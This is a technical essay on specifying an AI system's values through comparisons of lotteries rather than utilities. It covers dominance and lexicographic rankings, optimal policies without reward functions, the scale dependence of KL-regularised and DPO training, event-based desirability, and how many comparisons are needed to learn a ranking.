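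Russell therefore keeps dominance for infinite mixtures, in a slightly stronger form, and gives up continuity. He proves that a total preorder of lotteries, which may have countably infinitely many outcomes, satisfies his dominance condition exactly when lists of bounded numbers, compared lexicographically, represent it. The lists can be infinitely long, and can even have further entries after an infinite sequence. If the preorder is also continuous, a single bounded utility function represents it.

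A St Petersburg lottery can't occur in such a ranking. It would be better than each of its outcomes, but it is also a mixture of those outcomes, so by dominance it would be better than itself. Dropping continuity therefore doesn't resolve the paradox, although some philosophers have suggested that it might. The theorem allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, as survival is for the cautious traveller. She could also have an endless series of further concerns, each infinitely less important than the one before. But there can't be an endless series of lotteries each infinitely better than the one before, because we could mix them into a lottery better than all of them. Russell concludes that dominance rules out the puzzles about unbounded value but not those about infinite value, such as Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite consideration.

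Other defenders of unbounded value restrict the lotteries instead. If a person never gives positive probability to more than finitely many outcomes, she never has to rank L. Or she may allow infinite lotteries only if the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall fast enough for the expected value to be finite. Both restrictions avoid the contradiction, but they limit her beliefs as well as her preferences. Christiano doubts that they fit our actual uncertainty, since a realistic person should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg lottery. He also does not think it is enough to say that each decision involves finitely many outcomes. If a child might one day face any of infinitely many decisions, her parents already face infinitely many outcomes when they decide how to raise her.

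## Specifying a value learner by comparisons alone

Suppose a designer is building an assistant that books train tickets for a traveller. She could assign a utility to each outcome and have the assistant maximise expected utility, or she could give it a comparison rule, a procedure that takes two outcome distributions and returns one that is at least as good as the other. With a comparison rule, the assistant predicts the outcome distribution of each available policy, where a policy is a complete plan for every situation that may arise. It then follows a policy whose distribution no other beats.

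A comparison rule is enough to specify what an expected utility maximiser should do, because that depends only on its ranking of lotteries. Nobody has to choose between utilities such as (1, 0.8, 0) and (10, 8, 0), which differ only by an arbitrary scale. This argument covers one agent with one ranking. An assistant that serves several people, or that is unsure which of several rankings is correct, also has to weigh rankings against each other.

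Bowling and colleagues, who also start from preferences, assume that a policy's value depends only on the distribution of outcomes it produces. Not everyone accepts this. They discuss a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that it never reaches. Similarly, a designer might object to an assistant that would bribe a ticket clerk who asked for a bribe, even if no clerk ever asks. A comparison rule can't distinguish this assistant from an honest one, because both produce the same journeys. If the difference matters to the designer, she has to include it in the outcomes.

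### Choosing a policy by comparisons

With m policies, m − 1 comparisons are enough to find a best one. The assistant compares the first two, keeps the better, compares that with the third, and so on. By transitivity, the last one kept is at least as good as all the others.

The assistant can't do better by tossing a coin between policies, provided the ranking satisfies independence. Let p be the distribution of the best policy, and let q and r be those of any two others. Replacing p with q in one part of a mixture, and then with r in the other part, never improves it:

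p = αp + (1−α)p ≽ αq + (1−α)p ≽ αq + (1−α)r

This applies to a coin that the assistant tosses once, before it starts. Suppose that to reach the station, the traveller must turn left at the first of two identical junctions and right at the second. If she can't remember whether she has already passed one, her only fixed plans are "always left" and "always right", and both get her lost. Tossing a coin at each junction gets her to the station a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict independence, because tossing at each junction is a third policy rather than a mixture of the two fixed plans. The assistant has to include this policy in the list.

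When choices come one after another, the assistant can work backwards. Suppose the traveller has two routes. On route 1, she gets the fast train (A) with probability 0.5. Otherwise, she chooses between the slow train (B) and a connection that gives 0.7 A + 0.3 C, where C is no trip. Route 2 gives 0.85 A + 0.15 C and involves no further choice.

She can't compare the routes until she knows what she would do if she missed the fast train on route 1. She is indifferent between the slow train and a 0.8 chance of the fast one, so she prefers the slow train to the connection. Route 1 is therefore 0.5 A + 0.5 B. By independence, she can replace B with 0.8 A + 0.2 C:

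0.5 A + 0.5 B ~ 0.9 A + 0.1 C

Route 1 is better. If she had planned to take the connection, route 1 would have given 0.85 A + 0.15 C and tied with route 2.

She made two comparisons, the same number she would need to compare the three complete policies directly. In larger problems, working backwards takes far fewer comparisons. Ten decision points with two options each allow 1,024 policies, so comparing them directly takes 1,023 comparisons, but working backwards takes ten.

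### Optimal policies without a reward function

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, develop this procedure into a general theory. Earlier guarantees for systems that learn from preferences assumed that a hidden reward function had generated the preferences, an assumption that is hard to verify. Their model, the Direct Preference Process, replaces the reward function with a ranking of distributions over trajectories. The rest of the model consists of finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an environment whose responses may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a chatbot, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are its replies.

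A policy is optimal in this model if no other policy does better from any history that can occur. A total preorder alone doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, taking a certain action is good if the trajectory is sure to begin in a particular way, and bad otherwise. At first, it's uncertain how the trajectory will begin, so the best plan is never to take the action. Once the trajectory has begun in the right way, taking the action is better, so no single policy is best at both times.

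They rule out such cases by requiring consistency, which means that if p ≽ q, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. This is half of independence, which also requires the converse. They prove that if a total preorder is consistent, some optimal policy never randomises, and that working backwards, as the traveller did, finds such a policy. The proof does not use continuity.

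The theorem covers some rankings that have optimal policies even though no reward function represents them. Suppose a traveller considers any chance of a fatal crash unacceptable. Among journeys with no such risk, she prefers those with a higher chance of the fast train. Among journeys with some risk, she considers only the size of the risk. She therefore prefers the fast train to the slow one when both are safe, but is indifferent between them when each carries a 0.001 chance of a crash. Her ranking is consistent but violates independence, because mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie. The cautious traveller of the last section, who uses speed only to break ties in crash risk, is another example. Her ranking satisfies independence but violates continuity.

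This result is about whole rankings, and it matters less for individual choices. Suppose any two journeys on sale have crash risks that are either equal or at least one in a million apart. Then a designer can give the cautious traveller's assistant utilities of 1 for the fast train, 0 for the slow one and −2,000,000 for a crash. Reducing the risk by one in a million is then worth 2, and speed is never worth more than 1, so the assistant ranks the journeys on sale exactly as she does. But the designer has to know the smallest difference in advance, and a new timetable with a smaller one could require new utilities, whereas a comparison rule would not need to change.

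Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, also acknowledge that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They study agents whose rewards are lists of numbers, like the cautious traveller's, and show that two numbers are enough if there is a single infinitely bad event. In one example, some moves carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. The agent gives up a large reward to reduce its exposure to these moves, but pursues the reward where both directions are equally safe. They prove that such agents always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, depends only on the current state and works from every starting point. These properties of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore don't depend on continuity.

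An agent with limited memory may have no optimal policy in Colaço Carr and colleagues' sense. It has one exactly when, for every set of equally long histories that it can't tell apart, some action is best in all of them. For example, suppose someone wakes up at one of two identical stations, and should turn left at one and right at the other. She has no optimal policy in this sense because she can't make the best choice at both stations, but she can still compare her available policies at the start and pick the best one.

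### From comparisons to rewards

A designer whose ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can turn her comparisons into a reward. If the ranking also satisfies Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, that reward depends only on the latest step. The fifth condition requires that putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor is the same for every pair of futures and serves as the discount factor for that step.

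Suppose the factor is 1 and a traveller has an even chance of a wonderful holiday or a dull one. She can have a day's wait added before the wonderful holiday, if she gets it, or before the dull one. The condition requires her not to care which, because she has a 0.5 chance of waiting either way. Many people would care, since waiting for something wonderful may be worse, or more exciting, than waiting for something dull. Their preferences may still satisfy the other four axioms, but then the reward has to depend on more than the latest step.

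Bowling and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that constructs the rewards and discount factors from a ranking that meets all five conditions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates their theorem and treats reward as one way to write down a goal. One advantage of using rewards is that many planning and learning algorithms already work with rewards that depend only on the latest step. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, from a reward function and discount factor to the ordering of trajectory distributions they induce. It uses this ordering to build a metric for how well a reward is aligned. The ordering and the reward description are interchangeable as long as the agent simply chooses the best policy.

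### Training that depends on scale

Many systems don't simply choose the best policy. Developers of language models often train them to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model. If the reference gives each answer y the probability π₀(y), training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from the reference, and β sets how heavily it counts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

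π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, we can substitute the solution into the objective, which becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Since the divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, π* is the best policy.

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because it cancels against Z. But multiplying every reward by a constant does change the policy. Suppose the assistant chooses between a ticket for the unreliable fast line, 0.9 A + 0.1 C, and one for the slow train. The reference picks each half the time, and β is 0.1. With utilities (1, 0.8, 0), the rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and other versions of the same ranking give other rewards:

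| Utilities for A, B, C | Reward for fast line | Reward for slow train | Chance of choosing fast line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 73% |
| (2, 1.6, 0) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 88% |
| (10, 8, 0) | 9 | 8 | over 99.99% |

All three rows describe the same traveller, so here a comparison rule for outcome distributions doesn't determine what the assistant will do.

The premise that an expected utility maximiser needs only its ranking is still true, but the assistant isn't such a maximiser, because its objective violates independence. If it always buys the fast ticket, it scores 0.9 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.83. If it always buys the slow one, it scores about 0.73. If it tosses a fair coin, it matches the reference, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0.85, which is higher than the score of either policy in the mixture.

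Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile this kind of objective with expected utility. He studies agents that receive a bonus for the entropy, or spread, of their own choices, which amounts to using a reference that treats all actions alike. He applies independence only to randomness in the environment. For the agent's own choices he uses other axioms, including one under which the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values. Together, the axioms imply that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its value. He interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose for oneself.

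A traveller might not want an assistant that valued choice in this way. Suppose one counter sells a fast ticket and another sells ten identical slow ones. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy, the slow counter is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × log 10, or about 1.03, and the fast counter is worth 1. The assistant would choose the slow counter even though its ten tickets are identical. Pitis describes a related problem for language models. If ten of eleven equally good answers are paraphrases of each other, the exponential rule chooses one of the ten about 91 per cent of the time. He accepts that his axioms are inappropriate when actions are similar or correlated.

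No set of axioms determines the right strength for the penalty, as Pitis also points out, because only the ratio of reward scale to β affects the policy. Developers who tune both duplicate some of their work. The designer must therefore supply one number in addition to the ranking. She could express β as a fraction of the utility difference between the fast train and no trip, so that rescaling the utilities rescales β too. Or she could replace the penalty with a limit on the divergence and have the assistant choose the best policy within that limit. With a limit of about 0.11, the assistant buys the fast ticket 73 per cent of the time in every row of the table.

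It may seem that developers have already removed the reward function. In Direct Preference Optimization, they train a policy on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. But *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows how to recover reward differences from such a policy. If we take logarithms in the formula for π* and subtract one answer's equation from the other's, Z disappears:

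r(y) − r(y′) = β [log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π*(y′)/π₀(y′))].

So the trained policy still contains a reward, up to an added constant, and β sets its unit. The method also assumes that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards. A large difference then means people reliably prefer one answer, even if they think it is only slightly better.

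### Targets and penalties

A designer may want an assistant that stops looking once it finds something good enough. If she tells it to accept any ticket with an expected utility of at least 0.75, it accepts the slow train under (1, 0.8, 0) and rejects a 0.5 chance of the fast one. Under (10, 8, 0), it accepts even a 0.08 chance of the fast train, which now has an expected utility of 0.8. She can avoid this by telling it to accept anything at least as good as the lottery 0.75 A + 0.25 C.

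Other goals are about probabilities. Suppose the traveller wants the highest chance of the fast train that keeps her chance of no trip at or below 0.15. She rejects 0.8 A + 0.2 C and takes the slow train, B. Mixing each option evenly with B turns the first into 0.4 A + 0.5 B + 0.1 C, which meets her limit, and leaves the second unchanged. She now prefers the first, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above some level, and show that such goals can violate continuity too.

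Comparing the available tickets one by one isn't enough here. If the traveller chooses the gamble with probability 0.75 and the slow train otherwise, she gets 0.6 A + 0.25 B + 0.15 C, which meets her limit and is better than either ticket. Shakerinava and colleagues note that an agent with this kind of constraint may need to randomise, and that its best policy may depend on where it starts.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are hard to reduce to a single reward because they often take the form of minimum requirements. The argument depends on what the requirement applies to. If an animal needs enough food each day, we can give utility 1 to days on which it eats enough and 0 to the others, and independence holds. If the requirement applies to an average across possible days, independence can fail, because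 a feast on one possible day can make up for starvation on another. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recent work makes it easier to give agents goals such as keeping a total within a range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for such goals and uses Bowling and colleagues' theorem to connect them with ordinary rewards.

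Penalties raise the same problem of scale as divergence does. Suppose the fast ticket costs €8 more, and the assistant subtracts 0.02 from a ticket's expected utility for each euro. Under (1, 0.8, 0), the fast line's advantage of 0.1 is smaller than the penalty of 0.16, so the assistant buys the slow ticket. Under (10, 8, 0), the advantage is 1, so it buys the fast one. The assistant needs an exchange rate between money and travel, which comparisons can provide if price is part of the outcome. The traveller only has to say whether she prefers the fast line or the slow train with an extra €8. Comparisons can also replace a penalty for changing the surroundings too much, as long as the designer can describe such changes and knows how she feels about them.

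### Comparing events instead of outcomes

Everything so far assumes a list of outcomes, each strictly a description of a whole world. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that this is the wrong starting point. If outcomes are complete states of the universe described in the language of physics, an agent has to redefine its utility function whenever its theory of physics changes, even though people care about things like trains and other people. One can also always imagine adding another fact to a description, however detailed it is.

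Demski prefers a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences are about events. An event is something that may be true, such as "I get a train", and it leaves many details open. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a desirability V(E), which measures how welcome it would be to learn that E is true. If E and F can't both happen, then

V(E or F) = (P(E) V(E) + P(F) V(F)) / (P(E) + P(F)).

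Every event can be divided into smaller ones, so the theory never needs a complete outcome. If we have outcomes with utilities, an event's desirability is the expected utility given that it happens.

Comparisons between events depend on a person's beliefs as well as her values, which is a drawback for a designer who wants to specify values by comparisons. Suppose the traveller expects the fast train with probability 0.3 and the slow one with probability 0.5. "I get a train" then has desirability (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8)/0.8 = 0.875, so she would rather hear this than that she has a 0.85 chance of the fast train and otherwise no trip. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.7, its desirability is 0.825 and her preference reverses, although her values are the same. An assistant with better information about trains would have to separate her values from her beliefs. When she compares lotteries,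 she states the probabilities, so her answer depends only on her values.

The ranking of events may not even determine the beliefs. Suppose three events cover all possibilities, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and desirabilities 1, 0 and −1, and nobody cares about further detail within them. Changing the probabilities to 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125 and the desirabilities to 2/3, 0 and −2 leaves the ranking of events the same. For example, "the first or the third" has desirability 0 in both versions, and "the first or the second" lies between the first and the second in both. Bolker proved a general version of this result. If the assistant has its own probabilities, though, the desirabilities are again fixed except for their zero and unit.

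Demski's other argument concerns computation. Suppose a button may be pressed on any day from now on, and all that matters is whether anyone ever presses it. No program can calculate this utility by reading the history of the world, because after any number of days without a press, someone might still press it tomorrow. But the agent may be able to calculate its expected value. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to a first press on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that someone will still press the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which falls from 1/3 after one day to 1/9 after three.

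Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that the choice of concepts is a problem but doubts that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory solves it. A solution would have to specify the language in which an agent describes events and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that the agent behaves sensibly. She also thinks the theory is unnecessary, because a utility function can apply to descriptions in everyday terms while the agent learns the underlying physics separately. The traveller, for example, doesn't need a new description of the slow train when physicists discover a particle. Demski replies that people move between several ways of describing what they value, and that reconciling these may be philosophical work that never ends.

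Kosoy also challenges the button example by changing the probabilities. Suppose the world picks a computer program at random at the start, and someone presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A simple simulation can generate such histories. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, and no algorithm can compute that number exactly. Working with events therefore avoids the problem only for some beliefs. Demski hopes for a limit on how badly the agent can go wrong, and doesn't claim that it can always find these values exactly.

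The button also shows that "a policy no other beats" may not exist. Suppose pressing it on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth −1. Any policy that presses the button can be improved by waiting another day, but waiting forever is the worst choice of all. An assistant can therefore compare any two of these policies without finding a best one. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by assuming a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions.

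### What a comparison rule has to store

A comparison rule can't store an answer for every pair of lotteries over three outcomes, because there are infinitely many pairs, so it has to calculate the answers from finite information. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms and doesn't treat all lotteries as equally good, the rule only needs to store which outcomes are best and worst and the threshold probabilities of the others. For the traveller, it stores that A is best, C is worst and B has threshold 0.8.

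With the best outcome set to 1 and the worst to 0, these facts give the utilities (1, 0.8, 0), so the comparison rule does contain a utility function in this case. Specifying comparisons still helps the designer, because she doesn't have to defend 0.8 as a measure of how much the traveller enjoys the slow train. The assistant can store the utilities as (10, 8, 0) if that is convenient.

For other rankings, no single utility function is enough, and the rule has to use other numbers. The rule for the cautious traveller needs two numbers for each outcome, and the rule for someone with gaps in her preferences needs a set of utility functions. The rule for the traveller who finds any crash risk unacceptable needs the chance of a crash and, when that is zero, the chance of the fast train.

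Storage matters most when outcomes are long histories. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2 × 4¹⁰ = 2,097,152 trajectories, and the four axioms allow each to have its own utility. If the ranking also satisfies Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, one reward and one discount factor for each of the four observation-action pairs are enough. A utility function also helps when the assistant works backwards, because the assistant can replace everything that follows a decision with a single number instead of keeping a whole distribution over trajectories for each decision point. The traveller did this when she replaced the slow train with a 0.8 chance of the fast one.

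A designer could instead train a neural network that takes two outcome distributions and outputs which is better. Such a network need not contain a utility function, but its form allows it to rank p above q, q above r and r above p. With such a cycle, the policy that survives a series of comparisons would depend on the order in which the assistant makes them. If the network gives each distribution its own score and compares the scores, cycles are impossible, but it may still violate independence, and working backwards may lead to the wrong policy. If it scores only outcomes and averages those scores over each distribution, all four axioms hold automatically, even when the scores for particular outcomes are wrong.

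## Learning the ranking from a finite number of comparisons

So far we have assumed that the traveller's threshold probability for the slow train (B) is 0.8. A designer has to discover it by asking questions, and from each answer she learns only which of two lotteries the traveller prefers.

### Halving the interval

Decision theorists call the usual procedure the standard gamble. The designer offers a choice between the slow train for certain and a gamble that gives the fast train (A) with some probability and otherwise no trip (C). If the traveller takes the slow train, her threshold is above that probability, and if she takes the gamble, it is below. Each new question uses the midpoint of the interval that remains:

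| Chance of the fast train | Traveller's choice | Her threshold is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slow train | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | slow train | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | gamble | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | gamble | 0.75 and 0.8125 |

After k answers the interval has width 2⁻ᵏ, so ten answers fix the threshold to within 0.001.

Suppose there are ten outcomes. The designer can find the best and the worst with 13 comparisons. She pairs the outcomes off (5 comparisons), then finds the best of the five winners (4) and the worst of the five losers (4). She doesn't need to sort the other eight, because their thresholds will put them in order. At ten questions each, the eight thresholds take 80 questions, which makes 93 in all. No method using yes-or-no questions can guarantee this precision for the eight thresholds with fewer than 80 answers, because there are 2⁸⁰ possible combinations of intervals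 and 79 answers can distinguish only 2⁷⁹.

Small errors in the thresholds do little harm. If each threshold is within ε of its true value, so is every lottery's expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1, because it is an average of thresholds. The difference between two lotteries' expected utilities is then wrong by at most 2ε, so the designer can put them in the wrong order only if their true expected utilities differ by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.001, choosing the wrong lottery is at most as bad for the traveller as swapping a 0.002 chance of the best outcome for the same chance of the worst.

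A particular decision may need much less precision. Take the lotteries p = 0.5 A + 0.2 B + 0.3 C and q = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + 0.2 C. If the slow train's threshold is t, their expected utilities are 0.5 + 0.2t and 0.3 + 0.5t, so q is better whenever t is above 2/3. The first two answers in the table are enough to determine whether t is above 2/3.

The bound is less reassuring when the worst outcome is a disaster. Suppose the traveller would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash to get the fast train instead of the slow one. If the gamble is between the fast train and a crash, the slow train's threshold is 1 − 10⁻⁹, and she will choose the slow train about thirty times in a row before the designer learns anything about how she compares the two trains. If the designer stops after ten questions, the tolerated error of 0.002 means a 0.002 chance of dying. A better method is to measure the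 slow train against the fast train and no trip, as before, and then measure no trip against the fast train and a crash. The second measurement still takes many questions, but the designer needs to make it only once, however many ordinary outcomes there are.

Halving also cannot correct a mistake. If the traveller wrongly takes the gamble at 0.5 and answers correctly from then on, the interval closes in on 0.5. If her only mistake is at 0.8125, it closes in on 0.8125, which is only a small error. So mistakes do little harm when the options are nearly equal, which is when people are most likely to make them. The designer can guard against the more harmful ones by repeating questions. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only 35 per cent. If the designer asks each question five times and uses the majority answer,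 that chance rises to about 92 per cent. Repetition doesn't help against a bias that pushes every answer the same way, as the pull of certainty may.

### Learning from choices one did not design

Often the designer can't choose the questions and has only a record of past choices. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) works out which theories of choice can be learned from such records. It measures a theory's flexibility by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which the theory could explain every pattern of answers. If a theory has VC dimension 9, it can explain any answers to some set of nine questions, but for every set of ten, some pattern of answers would refute it.

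In their setting the probabilities are unknown. Each option pays a certain amount of utility in each state of the world, and the task is to learn how the person weighs the states. They compare expected utility with two theories meant for people who dislike unknown odds. In Choquet expected utility, a person's degrees of belief need not add up like probabilities. In max–min expected utility, she has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. For n states, the VC dimensions are:

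| Theory | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | n |
| Total preorders that satisfy independence | at most n + 1 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least the number of ways to choose half the states, at most 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Max–min, two states | 2 |
| Max–min, three or more states | infinite |

With ten states, the lower bound for Choquet expected utility is 252, and with twenty it is 184,756.

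A theory is learnable if, for any accuracy and any level of confidence, some number of randomly drawn choices is enough to predict new ones that well, whatever the person's ranking within the theory and whatever distribution the questions come from. A standard theorem says that this is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If the designer tolerates a chance ε of mispredicting the next choice and a chance δ of drawing an unlucky sample, the number of choices she needs is of the order of

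(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Expected utility is learnable from a number of choices proportional to the number of states. Choquet expected utility is also learnable in principle, but the number of choices needed grows exponentially with the number of states. Max–min expected utility with three or more states is not learnable unless one restricts the sets of distributions a person may have.

Basu and Echenique note that their methods also apply when the probabilities are known. In the half-plane picture, the order of two lotteries depends on which side of a plane the arrow between them lies. With n outcomes these arrows have n − 1 free entries, so the VC dimension is n − 1. For ten outcomes, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (9 + 3)/0.01 = 1,200 choices, up to a constant factor. The standard gamble needed about 90 questions because the designer could choose each one to test what she didn't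 yet know.

The second row of the table covers lexicographic rankings, such as the cautious traveller's, which uses speed only to break ties in crash risk. Dropping continuity raises the VC dimension by at most one, so her ranking is about as easy to learn as one that satisfies continuity. But learning a ranking here means predicting choices like those in the sample. Speed hardly ever affects her choices, so a system can predict nearly all of them without learning anything about her taste in speed.

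### Recovering a ranking and recovering a utility function

Good predictions on typical questions don't guarantee that the learner has found the right ranking. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study when the learner must eventually find it. An experimenter keeps asking batches of questions, and after each batch she picks any ranking that fits all the answers so far. The paper proves that her rankings converge to the same limit, whichever ones she picks, if the options used in the questions are dense in the space of options, the questions compare every pair of those options, and the candidate rankings form a suitable class.

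The main requirement on the class of rankings is local strictness. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of ties. Without some such restriction, the experimenter could always conclude that the person is indifferent between everything, because someone who likes x and y equally may still choose x. The class must also be closed, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its rankings. The class of all expected utility rankings over a finite set of prizes, excluding complete indifference, meets both requirements.

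Under expected utility, the experimenter can take all the lotteries from any convex region with positive volume, because independence extends the ranking from that region to the whole space of lotteries. For example, a designer could learn how the traveller ranks all journeys without ever offering her a gamble that leaves her at home more than half the time.

Chambers and colleagues also allow the person to make mistakes. The experimenter picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If the pairs are drawn at random and the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, this ranking still converges to the true one, even when the error rate varies from pair to pair in ways the experimenter doesn't know. For expected utility, they also give an upper bound on the number of answers needed, but it is very weak. With three prizes and error rates that stay below a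 half by a fixed margin, halving the tolerated error in the estimated ranking multiplies the bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The number actually needed may be far smaller.

Recovering a utility function is harder in one respect. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, give an example in which the experimenter has the right ranking from the start and her utilities still converge to something useless. In the traveller's case, suppose that after k answers the experimenter writes down the utilities

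(5 + 1/k, 5 + 0.8/k, 5).

For every k, these utilities represent the traveller's ranking exactly. As k grows, they approach (5, 5, 5), which represents a person who doesn't care whether she travels. The paper's example has the same problem even though it holds the overall size of the utilities fixed. It shows that a utility function can be unique up to the choice of zero and unit without being recoverable from ever larger sets of choices.

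The remedy is to fix the utility of both endpoints. Chambers and colleagues consider options that pay between a and b, where the amount may be random and may depend on the state of the world. They assume that more money is never worse, and set the utility of a to 0 and the utility of b to 1. If the rankings then converge to the right one, the utilities converge too, and for a wide family of theories the rule that combines the states also converges. The standard gamble fixes the endpoints in the same way. A designer who records thresholds can't run into the problem, because a threshold is part of the ranking.

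### Why sure outcomes are not enough

All these results assume that people compare lotteries, or options whose outcomes depend on the state. Suppose the traveller compares only sure outcomes, and says she prefers the fast train to the slow one and the slow one to no trip. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 for the slow train fits both answers, and asking her again doesn't narrow the range. Since q is better than p only if the threshold is above 2/3, the designer can't tell whether she would choose p or q.

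Most preference data for language models come from labellers who see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only such data can always find the model the developer likes best. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better-written answer to a history question. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while another cares more about style and prefers model 2. Both developers rank the responses to each prompt the same way, so they produce identical data. Any such algorithm must therefore return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

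The designer needs to ask about gambles that cross prompts, because the two developers in the proof agree about all lotteries over responses to the same prompt and differ only in how they weigh one prompt against the other. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's ranking of whole models satisfies the four axioms exactly when she ranks them by their total expected reward across prompts. These rewards are unique up to one common positive factor and a separate constant for each prompt. Comparisons within prompts would instead leave a separate unknown factor for each prompt. To compare across prompts, the designer could offer a choice between a small chance of correcting the medical answer and the certainty of polishing the other one. If the correction is worth 100 and the polish 0.2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the developer should be indifferent when that chance is 0.002.

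Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as a subject for future work and use money instead. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. This took the labellers roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response. Replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a list of common data structures received a value of 6.34, while replacing an explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly better one received 0.13. If such amounts cover every pair and reflect true values, a reward fitted to them leads to the best feasible model. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever it buys, and the labellers did not actually have to pay the amounts they gave.

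They then changed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to fit the stated amounts. In their first experiment, labellers judged three prompts and then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the new method favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time and DPO 83 per cent. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the new method was correct 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the labeller liked both models equally. This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence because it checks the result against a preference between whole models.

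In a second experiment, an artificial reward model supplied the preferences. The new method saw the exact differences in reward and DPO saw only which response was better, and the new method's average reward was 50 per cent higher. That shows how valuable strengths are when they contain no error, but people's stated amounts do contain error. Training on the real amounts gave smaller gains:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
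|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as a language model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is only style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method got about as many pairs right, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The second row uses the same kind of amounts that the method was trained to match, so the third and fifth rows are more independent tests.

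### Noise as a unit

Developers who have only comparisons of sure responses still end up with numerical rewards. They get them from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Solving this for the difference in rewards gives the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the traveller is distracted and answers the same questions many times. She picks the fast train over the slow one 69 per cent of the time and the slow train over no trip 96 per cent of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 0.8 and 3.2, which add up to 4. The slow train is therefore 3.2/4 = 0.8 of the way from no trip to the fast train, so the model recovers her threshold of 0.8 even though she never considered a gamble.

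It could do so because it uses her inconsistency as the unit of measurement. A difference of 1 between two options means that she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If she were more careful with every question, both logarithms might double, to 1.6 and 6.4, but their ratio would still give 0.8, so the overall level of noise is as arbitrary as the scale of a utility function.

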